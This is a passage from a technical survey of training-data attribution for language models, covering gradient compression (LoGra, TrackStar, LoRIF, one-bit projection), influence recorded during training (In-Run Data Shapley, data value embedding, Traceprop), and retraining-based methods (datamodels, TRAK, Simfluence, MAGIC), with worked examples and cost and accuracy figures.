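gradient = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ

where *x*ₜ is the layer's input at token *t* and δₜ is the error signal there. Each term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. LoGra uses a small random matrix P_in for the inputs and another, P_out, for the error signals:

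P_out × gradient × P_inᵀ = sum over tokens of (P_out δₜ)(P_in xₜ)ᵀ

The right-hand side can be computed without the full gradient. Suppose a token has the input (3, 1) and the error signal (2, −1). The full gradient then has the rows (6, 2) and (−3, −1). Projecting the input with (1, 1) gives 4, projecting the error signal with (1, −1) gives 3, and their product is 12. Applying the same two projections to the full gradient gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 1, which is also 12.

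For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, shrinking each side to 64 reduces the gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices together have about 524,000 entries, while a single matrix applied to the flattened gradient would have 69 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues put the total size of the projection matrices at about 1 GB instead of 128 TB.

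Discarding most of a gradient's directions sounds drastic, but damping already removes much of the contribution of some of them. Gradients tend to be small in directions with low curvature, and dividing by the curvature makes up for this. Under an assumption of Choe and colleagues about the typical size of gradients, what remains of a direction's contribution after damping is about

curvature ÷ (curvature + λ)

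A direction keeps 91% of its contribution if its curvature is ten times the damping, and 9% if its curvature is a tenth of the damping. One version of LoGra therefore uses K-FAC to choose projections that keep the directions with high curvature, while the other chooses its projections at random.

In tests on a small model, compressing the gradients made attribution less accurate. For the LoRIF study, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each of 100 random halves of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. EK-FAC, with uncompressed training gradients, had a linear datamodeling score of 0.39. LoGra scored 0.31 with 575 GiB of stored gradients, 0.21 with 144 GiB and 0.14 with 36 GiB. Projected gradients without curvature correction scored only 0.06 at 575 GiB, so on this task curvature correction mattered even more than the amount of storage.

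### TrackStar and an index of 365 million examples

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used two-sided projection on an entire pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two epochs on the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 365 million examples and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, works in this order:

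1. It computes the gradient of the loss on each example, summed over tokens, for every parameter except those of the token embeddings.
2. It divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. The optimiser, Adafactor, had already estimated these sizes during training.
3. It groups the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and treats the attention and multilayer-perceptron weights in each block separately. A two-sided projection reduces each of the 16 resulting matrices to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, for a total of 65,536 per example.
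4. It stores these numbers in an index and estimates the curvature from them, one block at a time.
5. It applies a curvature correction to the stored gradients and the query's gradient, scales each to unit length, and ranks the training examples by their dot product with the query.

The correction in step 5 mixes the curvature of the training gradients with that of a set of queries from the same task. Factual prompts built from one template, such as "… is located in the following country:", have similar gradients, and without the mixing, the top results tended to be texts that resembled the template. The mixture reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest shared components. It can change from task to task without a new pass through the training data.

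The index holds 365 million × 65,536 = 23.9 trillion numbers, which take up 95.7 TB at 4 bytes each. Chang and colleagues report 87 TB, which agrees if they counted in binary units (95.7 TB is 87.0 TiB). At the same precision, the full gradients would fill about 11.7 exabytes, so the projection reduced storage by a factor of about 120,000. Computing the gradients takes roughly half as much compute as the training run, because training went through the text twice and the index needs only one pass.

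Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on many subsets of its data was not feasible, so Chang and colleagues did not compute a linear datamodeling score. Instead, they took one more training step on each top-ranked example and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Over 5,415 factual prompts, the average rise was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar, 1.95 without the curvature correction in step 5, and 0.04 without both that correction and the scaling to unit length. Without the scaling, long texts rank above relevant ones because their gradients are large. TrackStar also beat keyword search by this measure, although keyword search found more passages that stated the fact.

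In the GPT-2 tests by Li and colleagues, TrackStar had a linear datamodeling score of 0.26 with 575 GiB of storage, below LoGra's 0.31. Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar's corrections for tracing facts, so they may not suit predicting the loss on Wikipedia text.

Chang and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as the index grew to 65,536 numbers per example, and only storage limits kept them from using more. For facts that appear more than 10,000 times in C4, fewer of the top examples stated the fact or mentioned what it was about. The researchers suspect that the model learns such facts early, which leaves only small gradients at the final checkpoint, a problem that a larger index would not solve.

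### Low-rank storage

LoRIF compresses the projected gradients a second time. A 64-by-64 table has 4,096 numbers, but the product of one column and one row can approximate it with only 128. This is a rank-1 approximation, and adding more column-and-row pairs raises the rank and the accuracy. Li and colleagues use the storage they save to keep more dimensions in the first projection.

A larger projection makes the curvature matrix unwieldy again. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, projecting each dimension to a quarter of its size leaves a gradient of about 147,000 numbers and a curvature matrix of 87 GB. LoRIF stores only the strongest few thousand directions of curvature and uses just the damping term for the rest.

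The table gives linear datamodeling scores from the same GPT-2 tests. "Large projection" keeps a quarter of each side of every layer.

| Method | Stored data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing training gradients | 2.1 GiB | 0.39 |
| Large projection, 16,384 curvature directions | 2,298 GiB | 0.39 |
| The same, stored at rank 32 | 511 GiB | 0.34 |
| Large projection, 4,096 curvature directions | 2,298 GiB | 0.35 |
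| The same, stored at rank 1 | 16.6 GiB | 0.21 |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 0.31 |
| LoGra | 144 GiB | 0.21 |

Storing the gradients at rank 1 made them 138 times smaller and lowered the score by about 41%. At rank 32, they were 4.5 times smaller and the score fell by 12%. Rank 1 captures only 30–38% of the squared size of GPT-2's projected gradients. But LoGra needed almost nine times as much storage for the same score, so roughly approximating a large projection used space better than storing a small one exactly.

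For larger models, Li and colleagues trained the model for one step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of its response rose, much as Chang and colleagues had. With the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 7B, the examples LoGra ranked highest raised the probability by 0.55%, and LoGra used 1,639 GiB of storage. Storing a projection of the same size at rank 1 gave a rise of 0.50% with 81 GiB, and a larger projection at rank 1 gave 0.99% with 647 GiB. On Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, LoRIF gave a rise of 0.39% with 1,335 GiB, while LoGra gave 0.18% with 1,815 GiB. Rank 1 also captured more of this model's gradients, between 55% and 74% of their squared size.

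Li and colleagues say the technique would also work with TrackStar. Storing each of its 16 tables at rank 1 would take 2,048 numbers per example instead of 65,536, which would reduce the index for C4 from 96 TB to 3 TB. Nobody has measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

### One bit per number

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, keep more numbers per example but store only the sign of each. For every linear layer, their method does the following:

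1. It expresses the gradient in EK-FAC's directions and keeps those with the most curvature, up to 262,144 per layer in the larger models.
2. It divides each number by the square root of the damped curvature in its direction. With the query's gradient treated in the same way, a plain dot product then gives the influence score.
3. It finds the combinations of these directions along which the training gradients are largest, using principal component analysis, and keeps perhaps 2,048 of them.
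4. It stores one bit for the sign of each remaining number, plus their average absolute size.

Suppose four numbers remain: 0.9, −1.1, 1.3 and −0.7. The method stores their signs (+, −, +, −) and their average size, 1.0. The query's numbers stay at full precision. If they are 1, −2, 1 and 0, the exact dot product is 0.9 + 2.2 + 1.3 = 4.4, and the one-bit version gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

Heo and colleagues prove that, among methods that store a fixed number of linear combinations of the gradient, steps 2 and 3 would minimise the average worst-case error in the scores if they were carried out exactly over all directions. The proof applies to queries up to a certain size and does not cover the shortcut in step 1 or the rounding in step 4.

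They tested the method on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. A half-precision gradient for the layers they studied takes up 162 MB. Compressed about 1,700 times, to 96 KB per example, the method had a higher linear datamodeling score than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method, GraSS, had at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, it scored close to uncompressed K-FAC. Uncompressed EK-FAC scored higher than K-FAC, so compressing to 384 KB lost about as much accuracy as using K-FAC's cruder curvature estimate would have. The loss was greater at 96 KB. For the comparison, the researchers reimplemented LoRIF with 256 curvature directions, far fewer than Li and colleagues used in their best configurations.

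Rounding to signs works only if the numbers have similar sizes, which step 2 probably helps to ensure. Heo and colleagues compared one-bit scores with 16-bit scores for the same number of stored values. The median correlation was between 0.89 and 0.92 for their method, but dropped to 0.09 for LoGra with random projections at the 96 KB setting, so just adding one-bit storage to an existing index could ruin it.

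They also applied the method to fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Retraining these would have taken too much computation, so they tested whether the compressed scores ranked 1,000 training examples in the same order as EK-FAC did. With less than 16 KB per example, the method was competitive with others that used over 100 times as much. Agreement with EK-FAC is a reasonable substitute for a retraining test because, on GPT-2, the configurations that agreed best with EK-FAC had also best predicted the results of retraining. However, it only measures what compression loses relative to EK-FAC, so it can't detect errors in EK-FAC itself.

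Storing 2,048 numbers per layer takes 72 KB per example for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which is close in size to Pythia-12B. At that size per example, an index of Pythia's 146 million training sequences would fill about 10.6 TB, compared with 3.5 exabytes for the full gradients. The matrices for step 3, which all examples share, would add roughly 0.3 TB. Building the index would still take about as much compute as one training run.

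## Recording influence while the model trains

Building an index of gradients after training takes about as much compute as training once, because it repeats the forward and backward passes from training. Nautiyal argues in *Traceprop* (2026) that this extra pass is avoidable, since the training loop already computes each example's gradient and then discards it.

For each layer, the backward pass computes an error signal for every token, and the program still holds the layer's inputs from the forward pass. One matrix multiplication combines these inputs and error signals into a gradient for the whole batch. Before that multiplication, each input and error signal belongs to a known example. A hook, a function that runs whenever a layer finishes its forward or backward pass, can read them without any change to the training code.

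### In-Run Data Shapley

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. In attribution, the participants are training examples and the result is the fall in the query's loss. An example's Shapley value is the average amount it lowers the loss when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the examples one at a time. Suppose training on document A alone would lower the loss by 0.3, training on an identical copy B alone would do the same, and training on both would lower it by 0.4. A contributes 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2, and so is B's. These values add up to the full 0.4, whereas leave-one-out scores would be 0.1 each. The Shapley value is the only division that always adds up to the total, gives interchangeable examples equal scores, gives zero to examples that change nothing, and lets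 scores for several queries be added together.

Computing it for a whole training set would require retraining on an enormous number of subsets. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead compute it for each training step and add up the results. The participants in a step are the examples in its batch, and the result is how far the query's loss would fall if the update used only some of them. Even a batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets, so they approximate the fall with a Taylor expansion. Let *g*_z be the gradient of an example, *g*_q the gradient of the query, H_q the curvature of the query's loss, and η the learning rate divided by the batch size. If *G* is the sum of the gradients in the chosen subset, then

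fall in the query's loss ≈ η × (*g*_q · *G*) − (η²/2) × (*G* · H_q*G*)

With only the first term, an example adds the same amount whichever others are in the subset. Its Shapley value for the step is therefore that amount:

score of *z* ≈ η × (*g*_q · *g*_z)

The sum of this first-order term over the steps that used *z* is TracIn's gradient product, computed at every training step instead of at saved checkpoints. The second-order version subtracts (η²/2) × (*g*_z · H_q*G*), where *G* now covers the whole batch. This correction lowers the scores of examples that overlap with others. If the loss in the example with documents A and B were exactly quadratic, the first-order score would be 0.4 for each document and the correction would reduce it to 0.2.

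### Dot products without per-example gradients

The gradient products would still be expensive if the program had to form each example's gradient. For a linear layer, however, a single token's gradient is the product of its error signal and its input, so the dot product of two such gradients splits into two much shorter ones:

*g*_q · *g*_z = (input of *q* · input of *z*) × (error signal of *q* · error signal of *z*)

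Suppose the training token has the input (3, 1) and the error signal (2, −1), and the query token has the input (1, 2) and the error signal (1, 1). The dot product of the inputs is 5 and that of the error signals is 1, so their product is 5. Multiplying the full gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives 6 + 4 − 3 − 2, which is also 5. For whole texts, the program sums these products over every pair of a training token and a query token.

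Wang, Mittal and colleagues call this the ghost dot-product. They add the query to the batch, so one backward pass produces everything needed to compute the scores, but they leave the query out of the parameter update. The second-order version needs one more backward pass. The table gives their speeds for GPT-2 small on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

| | Examples per second | Share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
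| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 100% |
| First-order scores, ghost method | 70.5 | 93% |
| Second-order scores, ghost method | 34.4 | 45% |
| First-order scores, forming each gradient | 4.2 | 6% |
| Second-order scores, forming each gradient | 1.8 | 2% |

The added compute grows with the number of queries, because each query has to go through the model at every step, like an extra training sequence. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences, one query of the same length would add about 0.1% to the training compute, and 1,000 queries would roughly double it.

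To test the scores, Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, using the Pile's validation set as the query. About 16% of the training text had negative second-order scores, meaning that it raised the validation loss. A new model trained without that text reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Removing text chosen by influence functions helped slightly less. Some of the removed text was low quality, and some may just have been unlike the validation set. Computing the scores required a full training run, so only later runs benefit.

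Wang, Mittal and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write new texts that covered the same topics as training passages but shared almost no wording with them. On average, the original passage ranked about 142nd out of 320,000 by second-order score, compared with 292nd for influence functions and 20,917th for keyword search. They conclude that the owners of training text should receive compensation even when a model's output does not resemble their text. The ranking is evidence of a connection that keyword search misses, but it doesn't measure how the model's output would have changed without the passage.

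### A version for Adam

The formulas above assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with Adam or AdamW. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the example's gradient with the update Adam would make from it. Adam's scaling depends on the square of the gradient, which rules out the ghost dot-product. To get around this, the method holds Adam's earlier averages fixed and approximates the scaling with a linear function.

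For GPT-2 small, training with the corrected scores ran at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory. In a single Adam run, the exact corrected formula had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured effect of one update, compared with 0.84 for the original formula. The straight-line approximation had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact formula.

Ding and colleagues also report a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores that assume plain gradient descent and scores that account for Adam. But the two sets of scores come from separately trained models, so the low correlation reflects real differences between the runs as well as the error in the formula.

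All these tests concern the immediate effect of a single update. Later training can erase that effect, but neither In-Run Data Shapley nor TracIn accounts for this.

### Data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate what would happen to the final model if one step had left out an example and every later batch had stayed the same. As in SOURCE, each later step multiplies the example's effect on the parameters by a factor of (I − ηH). SOURCE averages the curvature over long segments of training, while data value embedding uses a separate factor for every step. For an example *z* used at step *s* of a run whose last step is *T*:

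embedding of *z* = η_s × (I − η_T H_T) × … × (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) × *g*_z

influence of *z* on *q* = (gradient of *q* at the final model) · (embedding of *z*)

The embedding is a list of numbers that describes what remains of the example's update at the end of training. Computing it directly would require the curvature at every step. Wang, Song and colleagues approximate each step's curvature from the gradients of the examples in its batch, which allows a recursion that runs backwards through training:

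1. Start at the last step with a square table M filled with zeros.
2. For each example in the step's batch, compute its embedding as η × (*g* − M*g*).
3. For each of these examples, multiply the embedding, as a column, by the gradient, as a row, and add the resulting table to M. Then move one step earlier and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the last two training steps used example A, with gradient (1, 1), and then example B, with gradient (2, 0), both at a learning rate of 0.1. B's embedding is (0.2, 0). M then has 0.4 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so A's embedding is 0.1 × (1 − 0.4, 1) = (0.06, 0.1). Training on B removed 40% of A's effect on the first parameter and none of its effect on the second. If the earlier step had used a copy of B instead of A, the earlier copy's embedding would be (0.12, 0), so the later copy would get more credit.

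In practice, the training program compresses each example's gradient with a two-sided projection like LoGra's and saves it. The recursion runs afterwards on the saved gradients, one layer at a time, without the model. Anyone can then score a new query by computing its gradient at the final model and taking one dot product per training example.

This recursion would be slow for a long run because each step depends on the ones after it. Wang, Song and colleagues divide training into segments at points they call influence checkpoints and run the recursion on all the segments at once. With ten segments, it could finish up to ten times sooner, though the total computation would not fall. For each segment, the program also stores the product of the (I − ηH) factors as one matrix. Multiplying an embedding by the matrices of all the later segments carries it forward to the end of training. Stopping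 the multiplication at an earlier segment gives the example's influence on an intermediate model, which let the researchers follow the influence of early and late examples through training.

Wang, Song and colleagues tested the method on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile. The embeddings took up 171 GB, almost the same as LoGra's 170 GB. On one A100 GPU, the recursion processed 668 examples per second with 0.84 GB of memory, while LoGra processed 42 per second with 63.6 GB. However, LoGra's figure includes computing the gradients, whereas the recursion starts from gradients saved during training. They say the program can write the gradients to disk in the background without delaying training. At the same size per example, embeddings for the whole Pile would take up about 17 TB.

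For a small image classifier trained with plain gradient descent, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured effect of leaving an image out of one epoch, and 0.68 with the effect of leaving it out of all ten. The scores are less accurate for models trained with AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* tested the same recursion on GPT-2 and found correlations of 0.37 to 0.48, depending on the learning rate. A version that follows AdamW's updates scored 0.73 to 0.84. On the billion-parameter Llama 3.2-1B, the original recursion scored 0.16 to 0.33 and the AdamW version scored 0.28 to 0.67. In tests on small image classifiers, errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after the example. The language-model tests used fine-tuning or short continued training, so accuracy could be lower for text from early in a long pretraining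 run.

### Traceprop

Traceprop also saves compressed gradients during training, but it estimates the curvature in the same pass. The hooks project each layer's inputs and error signals to a few dimensions and combine them into a compressed gradient for each example. The program also accumulates small versions of K-FAC's two tables from these projections and uses their inverses to correct the scores when a query arrives.

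Nautiyal compared Traceprop with LogIX, the software that implements LoGra, during LoRA fine-tuning on one A100 GPU. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time, and about two-thirds of that increase came from estimating the curvature. LogIX added 10.7% in its fastest configuration. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. Nautiyal could not explain why the overhead grew and advised caution about extrapolating beyond that size.

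The runs on the smaller model lasted only 200 steps, with eight 128-token sequences per batch. Traceprop also kept only 64 numbers (8 × 8) per layer, while TrackStar keeps 4,096 for each of its tables. A more detailed record could slow training more.

The accuracy results come from much smaller models. On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop had a linear datamodeling score of 0.641 and LogIX 0.639, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the curvature correction, Traceprop scored 0.586. On a 160-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, both methods scored about 0.07, too low for a meaningful comparison. Traceprop's scores were also no better than gradient size alone at finding mislabelled examples.

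Recording during training uses each example's gradient from the step that trained on it, instead of its gradient from the final model. Nautiyal compared the two kinds of gradient in one GPT-2 fine-tuning run, using TRAK's estimator. Gradients recorded during training scored 0.17 and gradients from the final model scored 0.10, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07. This is weak evidence that recording during training improves accuracy, but there is no sign that it reduces accuracy.

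Pretraining updates all of a model's layers, while LoRA trains only small added matrices, but recording influence should still add only a modest amount of arithmetic. For one of Pythia-12B's 5,120-by-5,120 layers, training takes about 79 million multiplications per token. Projecting the input and the error signal to 64 dimensions each and combining them would take about 0.66 million, or 0.8% as many. If the program stored 65,536 half-precision numbers per sequence, as many as TrackStar keeps, it would write 134 MB per training step and 19 TB over the whole run.

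### Recording in advance or computing afterwards

In-Run Data Shapley cannot help with an unexpected output after a model's release, because developers must choose the queries before training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues reply that developers often know their queries in advance, such as when they want to improve results on a public benchmark. For later queries, they suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints, but they acknowledge that it is unclear which checkpoints to save. Storing compressed gradients avoids the problem but takes terabytes of disk space.

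A developer also has to decide in advance what else to keep. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, the training logs held only hashes, short codes that cannot be turned back into text. So the analysis of individual rollouts had to use new ones generated from a saved checkpoint instead of those that had trained the model.

All three kinds of record describe one training run with one data order, which helps when explaining a deployed model but is a weakness when judging what a document would be worth to the next model. Removing text that had scored badly in one GPT-2 run made a new run faster, so some of the information does carry over. But a document's value also depends on the training method. Ding and colleagues estimated Shapley values by repeated retraining and found a correlation of only 0.06 between values under plain gradient descent and values under Adam, though noise in the estimates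 may account for part of the disagreement.

Recording saves no compute if the model is already trained. Getting a record for Pythia-12B would mean repeating the training run, which takes as much compute as indexing its gradients at the final checkpoint. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest a substitute that computes each example's gradient at the first checkpoint after its training step and then runs the recursion as usual. This also takes about as much compute as a training run, and it has the errors that come from using a checkpoint up to 1,000 steps later. For a developer who hasn't started training, recording would take about a ninth as much compute as a separate pass over the same data, if the overhead stayed near 11%.

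Large training runs spread the work over many GPUs, which makes it harder to capture gradients. When each GPU holds the full model and processes its own share of the batch, a hook can record the local examples without contacting the other GPUs. Nautiyal tested this with GPT-2 on two GPUs and found no measurable slowdown, although the test left out the curvature estimate. Very large models also have their parameters divided among GPUs, which the dattri-LLM library of Liu and colleagues supports. In-Run Data Shapley also requires every GPU to have the query's inputs and error signals to compare with its own examples. If a batch must be split into smaller pieces to fit in memory, Wang, Mittal and colleagues expect the extra backward passes to increase the running time.

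## Retraining models and differentiating through a training run

The formulas used to record influence during training only approximate what a model would have learned without an example. Some researchers consider these approximations too inaccurate and do several extra training runs, or even thousands, to get a better answer. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested TRAK and EK-FAC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For a small image classifier, the methods' predictions had a correlation of only 0.25 with the actual results. For a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters, they were no better than random guesses.

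### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a trained model's output on one query from a list of the examples in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, built them as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, for example half of it.
2. Train a model on the subset and record its output on the query.
3. Repeat many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression with one input per training example, equal to 1 if the example was in the subset and 0 if not. The coefficients are the influence scores.

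Suppose the training set has three examples, A, B and C, and a higher output is better. Models trained on A and B, on A and C, and on B and C have outputs of 5, 4 and 3. Adding scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduces all three outputs. Real outputs vary from run to run and real datasets have far more examples, so the regression needs many more models. Ilyas and colleagues also penalised large scores in a way that sets many of them to zero, because they expected each output to depend on only some of the examples.

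"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" reports training 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. It also reports results for other subset sizes, including 1.5 million models trained on random tenths. Training on half the data took 17 seconds per model on one Nvidia A100 GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could train all 300,000 in about a week. The same models can be used for any number of queries.

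The predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output of new models trained on other random subsets. The scores also showed that, for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make a retrained model misclassify the image.

Training 300,000 models, each on half the data, takes as much compute as 150,000 full training runs, which rules out datamodels for large language models. Datamodels also describe the average behaviour of an architecture and training method, not one particular model.

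### Getting by with fewer models

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to make similar predictions from far fewer models. It replaces the trained network with a simpler model for which statisticians already have a formula for leaving out an example. TRAK has five steps:

1. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. The output is the log-odds of the correct answer, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. This turns training into logistic regression, with each example's gradient as its input.
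2. It shortens the gradients by random projection.
3. It applies the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, slightly simplified.
4. It averages the results over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. It moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, which reduces noise.

For a single network, the score is

score(*z*, *q*) = φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_z × (1 − *p*_z)

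where φ_z and φ_q are the compressed gradients of the example and the query, Φ is the table of all the training examples' compressed gradients, and *p*_z is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for *z*. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has the same role as the curvature in an influence function.

Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the compute on average. TRAK with 100 models was about as effective at finding fragile classifications in CIFAR-10 as datamodels with 50,000. The two methods agreed less about individual images, with a rank correlation of 0.26 between their scores.

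The TRAK paper also tested using checkpoints from the same training run in place of independent models. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's linear datamodeling score was 0.355 with 100 independent models and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs. Using checkpoints this way would save less in one-pass pretraining, where computing every example's gradient at one checkpoint takes as much compute as a training run. Training 100 models on half the data and computing every example's gradient at each would take the compute of about 150 training runs. Using 100 checkpoints from five such runs would still take about 103.

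TRAK also did well in a retraining test on a language model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on short texts that stated facts. Keyword search was better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But fine-tuning again without the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% when the texts removed were those ranked highest by keyword search and 12% when they were those labelled as stating the facts.

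*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot, but TRAK can still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projecting the gradients to too few dimensions can destroy that ability. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes Pythia-12B if each of its 146 million sequences counts as one example.

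### Learning from recorded loss curves

Loss curves from several runs with different batches can help divide the credit within a batch, which a single curve cannot do. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, use such curves to fit a simulator of training. Given a planned sequence of batches, the simulator predicts the query's loss after every step, so researchers can ask what would happen if they removed, repeated or reordered examples. Its equation is

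L_t = αL_{t−1} + β

where L_t is the query's loss after step *t*. Each training example has one number that contributes to α and another that contributes to β, and the simulator adds these up over the batch. With β alone, an example would change the loss by the same amount whenever it appeared. Guu and colleagues show that TracIn and influence functions both make this assumption. The α term makes the change depend on how high the loss already is.

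Suppose two equivalent examples each have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0, and each batch contains one example. If the loss starts at 100, the first example cuts it to 50 and the second cuts it to 25. The second example lowers the loss by half as much because it came later. If the order were reversed, the other example would have the smaller effect.

A simulator for one query has 2*n* unknowns for *n* training examples, so it needs recordings of at least about 2*n* training steps. With one example per batch, two epochs would provide that many steps. Guu and colleagues found 20*n* to 60*n* steps more than sufficient. These figures seem to count examples processed, not batches. In their smaller experiments, 20 runs processed 5,120 examples from a pool of 100, or about 51*n*.

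Large batches make this requirement much harder to meet. One pass through Pythia's data has *n*/1,024 steps, so recording 2*n* steps would take about 2,048 passes. Guu and colleagues argue that a few extra runs are feasible because developers often retrain a model several times anyway. They note that pretraining a large language model is an exception because one run can take months.

Their main experiments fine-tuned a small set of added parameters in T0, a language model with three billion parameters. Each run trained for four epochs on 64 examples from the pool of 100. They used 20 runs to fit the simulator, two to choose a setting and ten for testing. The two tasks were COPA, in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and RTE, in which it decides whether one text follows from another. Lower error and higher correlation are better.

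| Method | COPA, squared error | COPA, rank correlation | RTE, squared error | RTE, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn with 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| Simulator with β only | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Full simulator | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The squared error covers the whole loss curve. The full simulator had a lower error than TracIn even though Guu and colleagues rescaled TracIn's curves to fit the true ones as well as possible. When they fine-tuned all the parameters instead, the full simulator's rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 across models and tasks.

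Unlike the linear datamodeling score, this rank correlation measures whether the simulator correctly orders different test questions by their final loss. A simulator could do well by learning which questions usually end with a higher loss, without learning which training examples caused the difference. The results are therefore better evidence that Simfluence can predict loss curves than that its scores for individual examples are right.

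Simfluence also cannot score a training example that was missing from the recorded runs. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GPTfluence, which computes each example's contributions to α and β from its text. A pretrained language model turns the training example and the query into lists of numbers, and the simulator learns how to combine them. The simulator can also use the losses from several earlier steps instead of only the last one.

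Chai and colleagues recorded more than 350 training runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned the largest model on instructions from a mixture of tasks, GPTfluence had an average squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.93 for Simfluence. Its average rank correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.88. When they fine-tuned on one task at a time, the rank correlations were almost equal, at 0.933 and 0.931. All the runs were fine-tuning runs, so the need to repeat training remains an obstacle for pretraining.

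### Differentiating the final loss

MAGIC works with a single training run. It gives every training example a weight, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is removed. It then computes the exact derivative of the final loss on a query with respect to each weight. To predict how removing a set of examples would change that loss, it adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. It trains on example A and then on example B with a learning rate of 0.5. A's loss is ½(θ − 4)², B's is ½(θ − 6)² and the query's is ½(θ − 5)². Training on A moves θ from 0 to 2, and training on B moves it to 4, where the query's loss is 0.5. MAGIC then works backwards:

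1. At the end of training, the derivative of the query's loss with respect to θ is 4 − 5 = −1.
2. The step on B raised θ by 2, so the derivative with respect to B's weight is −1 × 2 = −2.
3. The step on B also halved any earlier change in θ, so the derivative with respect to θ before that step is −0.5.
4. The step on A raised θ by 2, so the derivative with respect to A's weight is −0.5 × 2 = −1.

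Lowering B's weight by 1% would raise the query's loss by 0.0202, close to the derivative's prediction of 0.02. Removing B entirely would raise the loss by 4, twice the prediction of 2. The loss is not linear in B's weight, so the derivative is accurate only for small changes, and removing B takes away half of the training data.

Unlike SOURCE, MAGIC follows every training step exactly, including the changes in Adam's running averages.

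### Trading memory for recomputation

Differentiating through a training run means working backwards from the last step, which requires the parameters and optimiser state from every step. Storing them all for Pythia-12B would take about 21 petabytes, at 144 GB per state and 143,000 steps. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) avoid storing every state with an algorithm called Replay, which saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the rest.

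The table compares several ways to recover the states of a 16-step training run in reverse order. The states are numbered from 0 (before the first step) to 15 (before the last).

| States saved during training | Most states in storage at once | Steps to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Every second state | 9 | 8 |
| Every fourth state | 7 | 12 |
| States 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15 | 5 | 17 |
| State 0 only | 2 | 120 |

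When every fourth state is saved, the program restarts from state 12 and reruns three steps to recover states 13, 14 and 15. It works backwards through them, deletes them and restarts from state 8. The fourth row uses repeated halving. After finishing with states 8 to 15, the program restarts from state 0, saves states 4, 6 and 7 on the way, and continues the same way.

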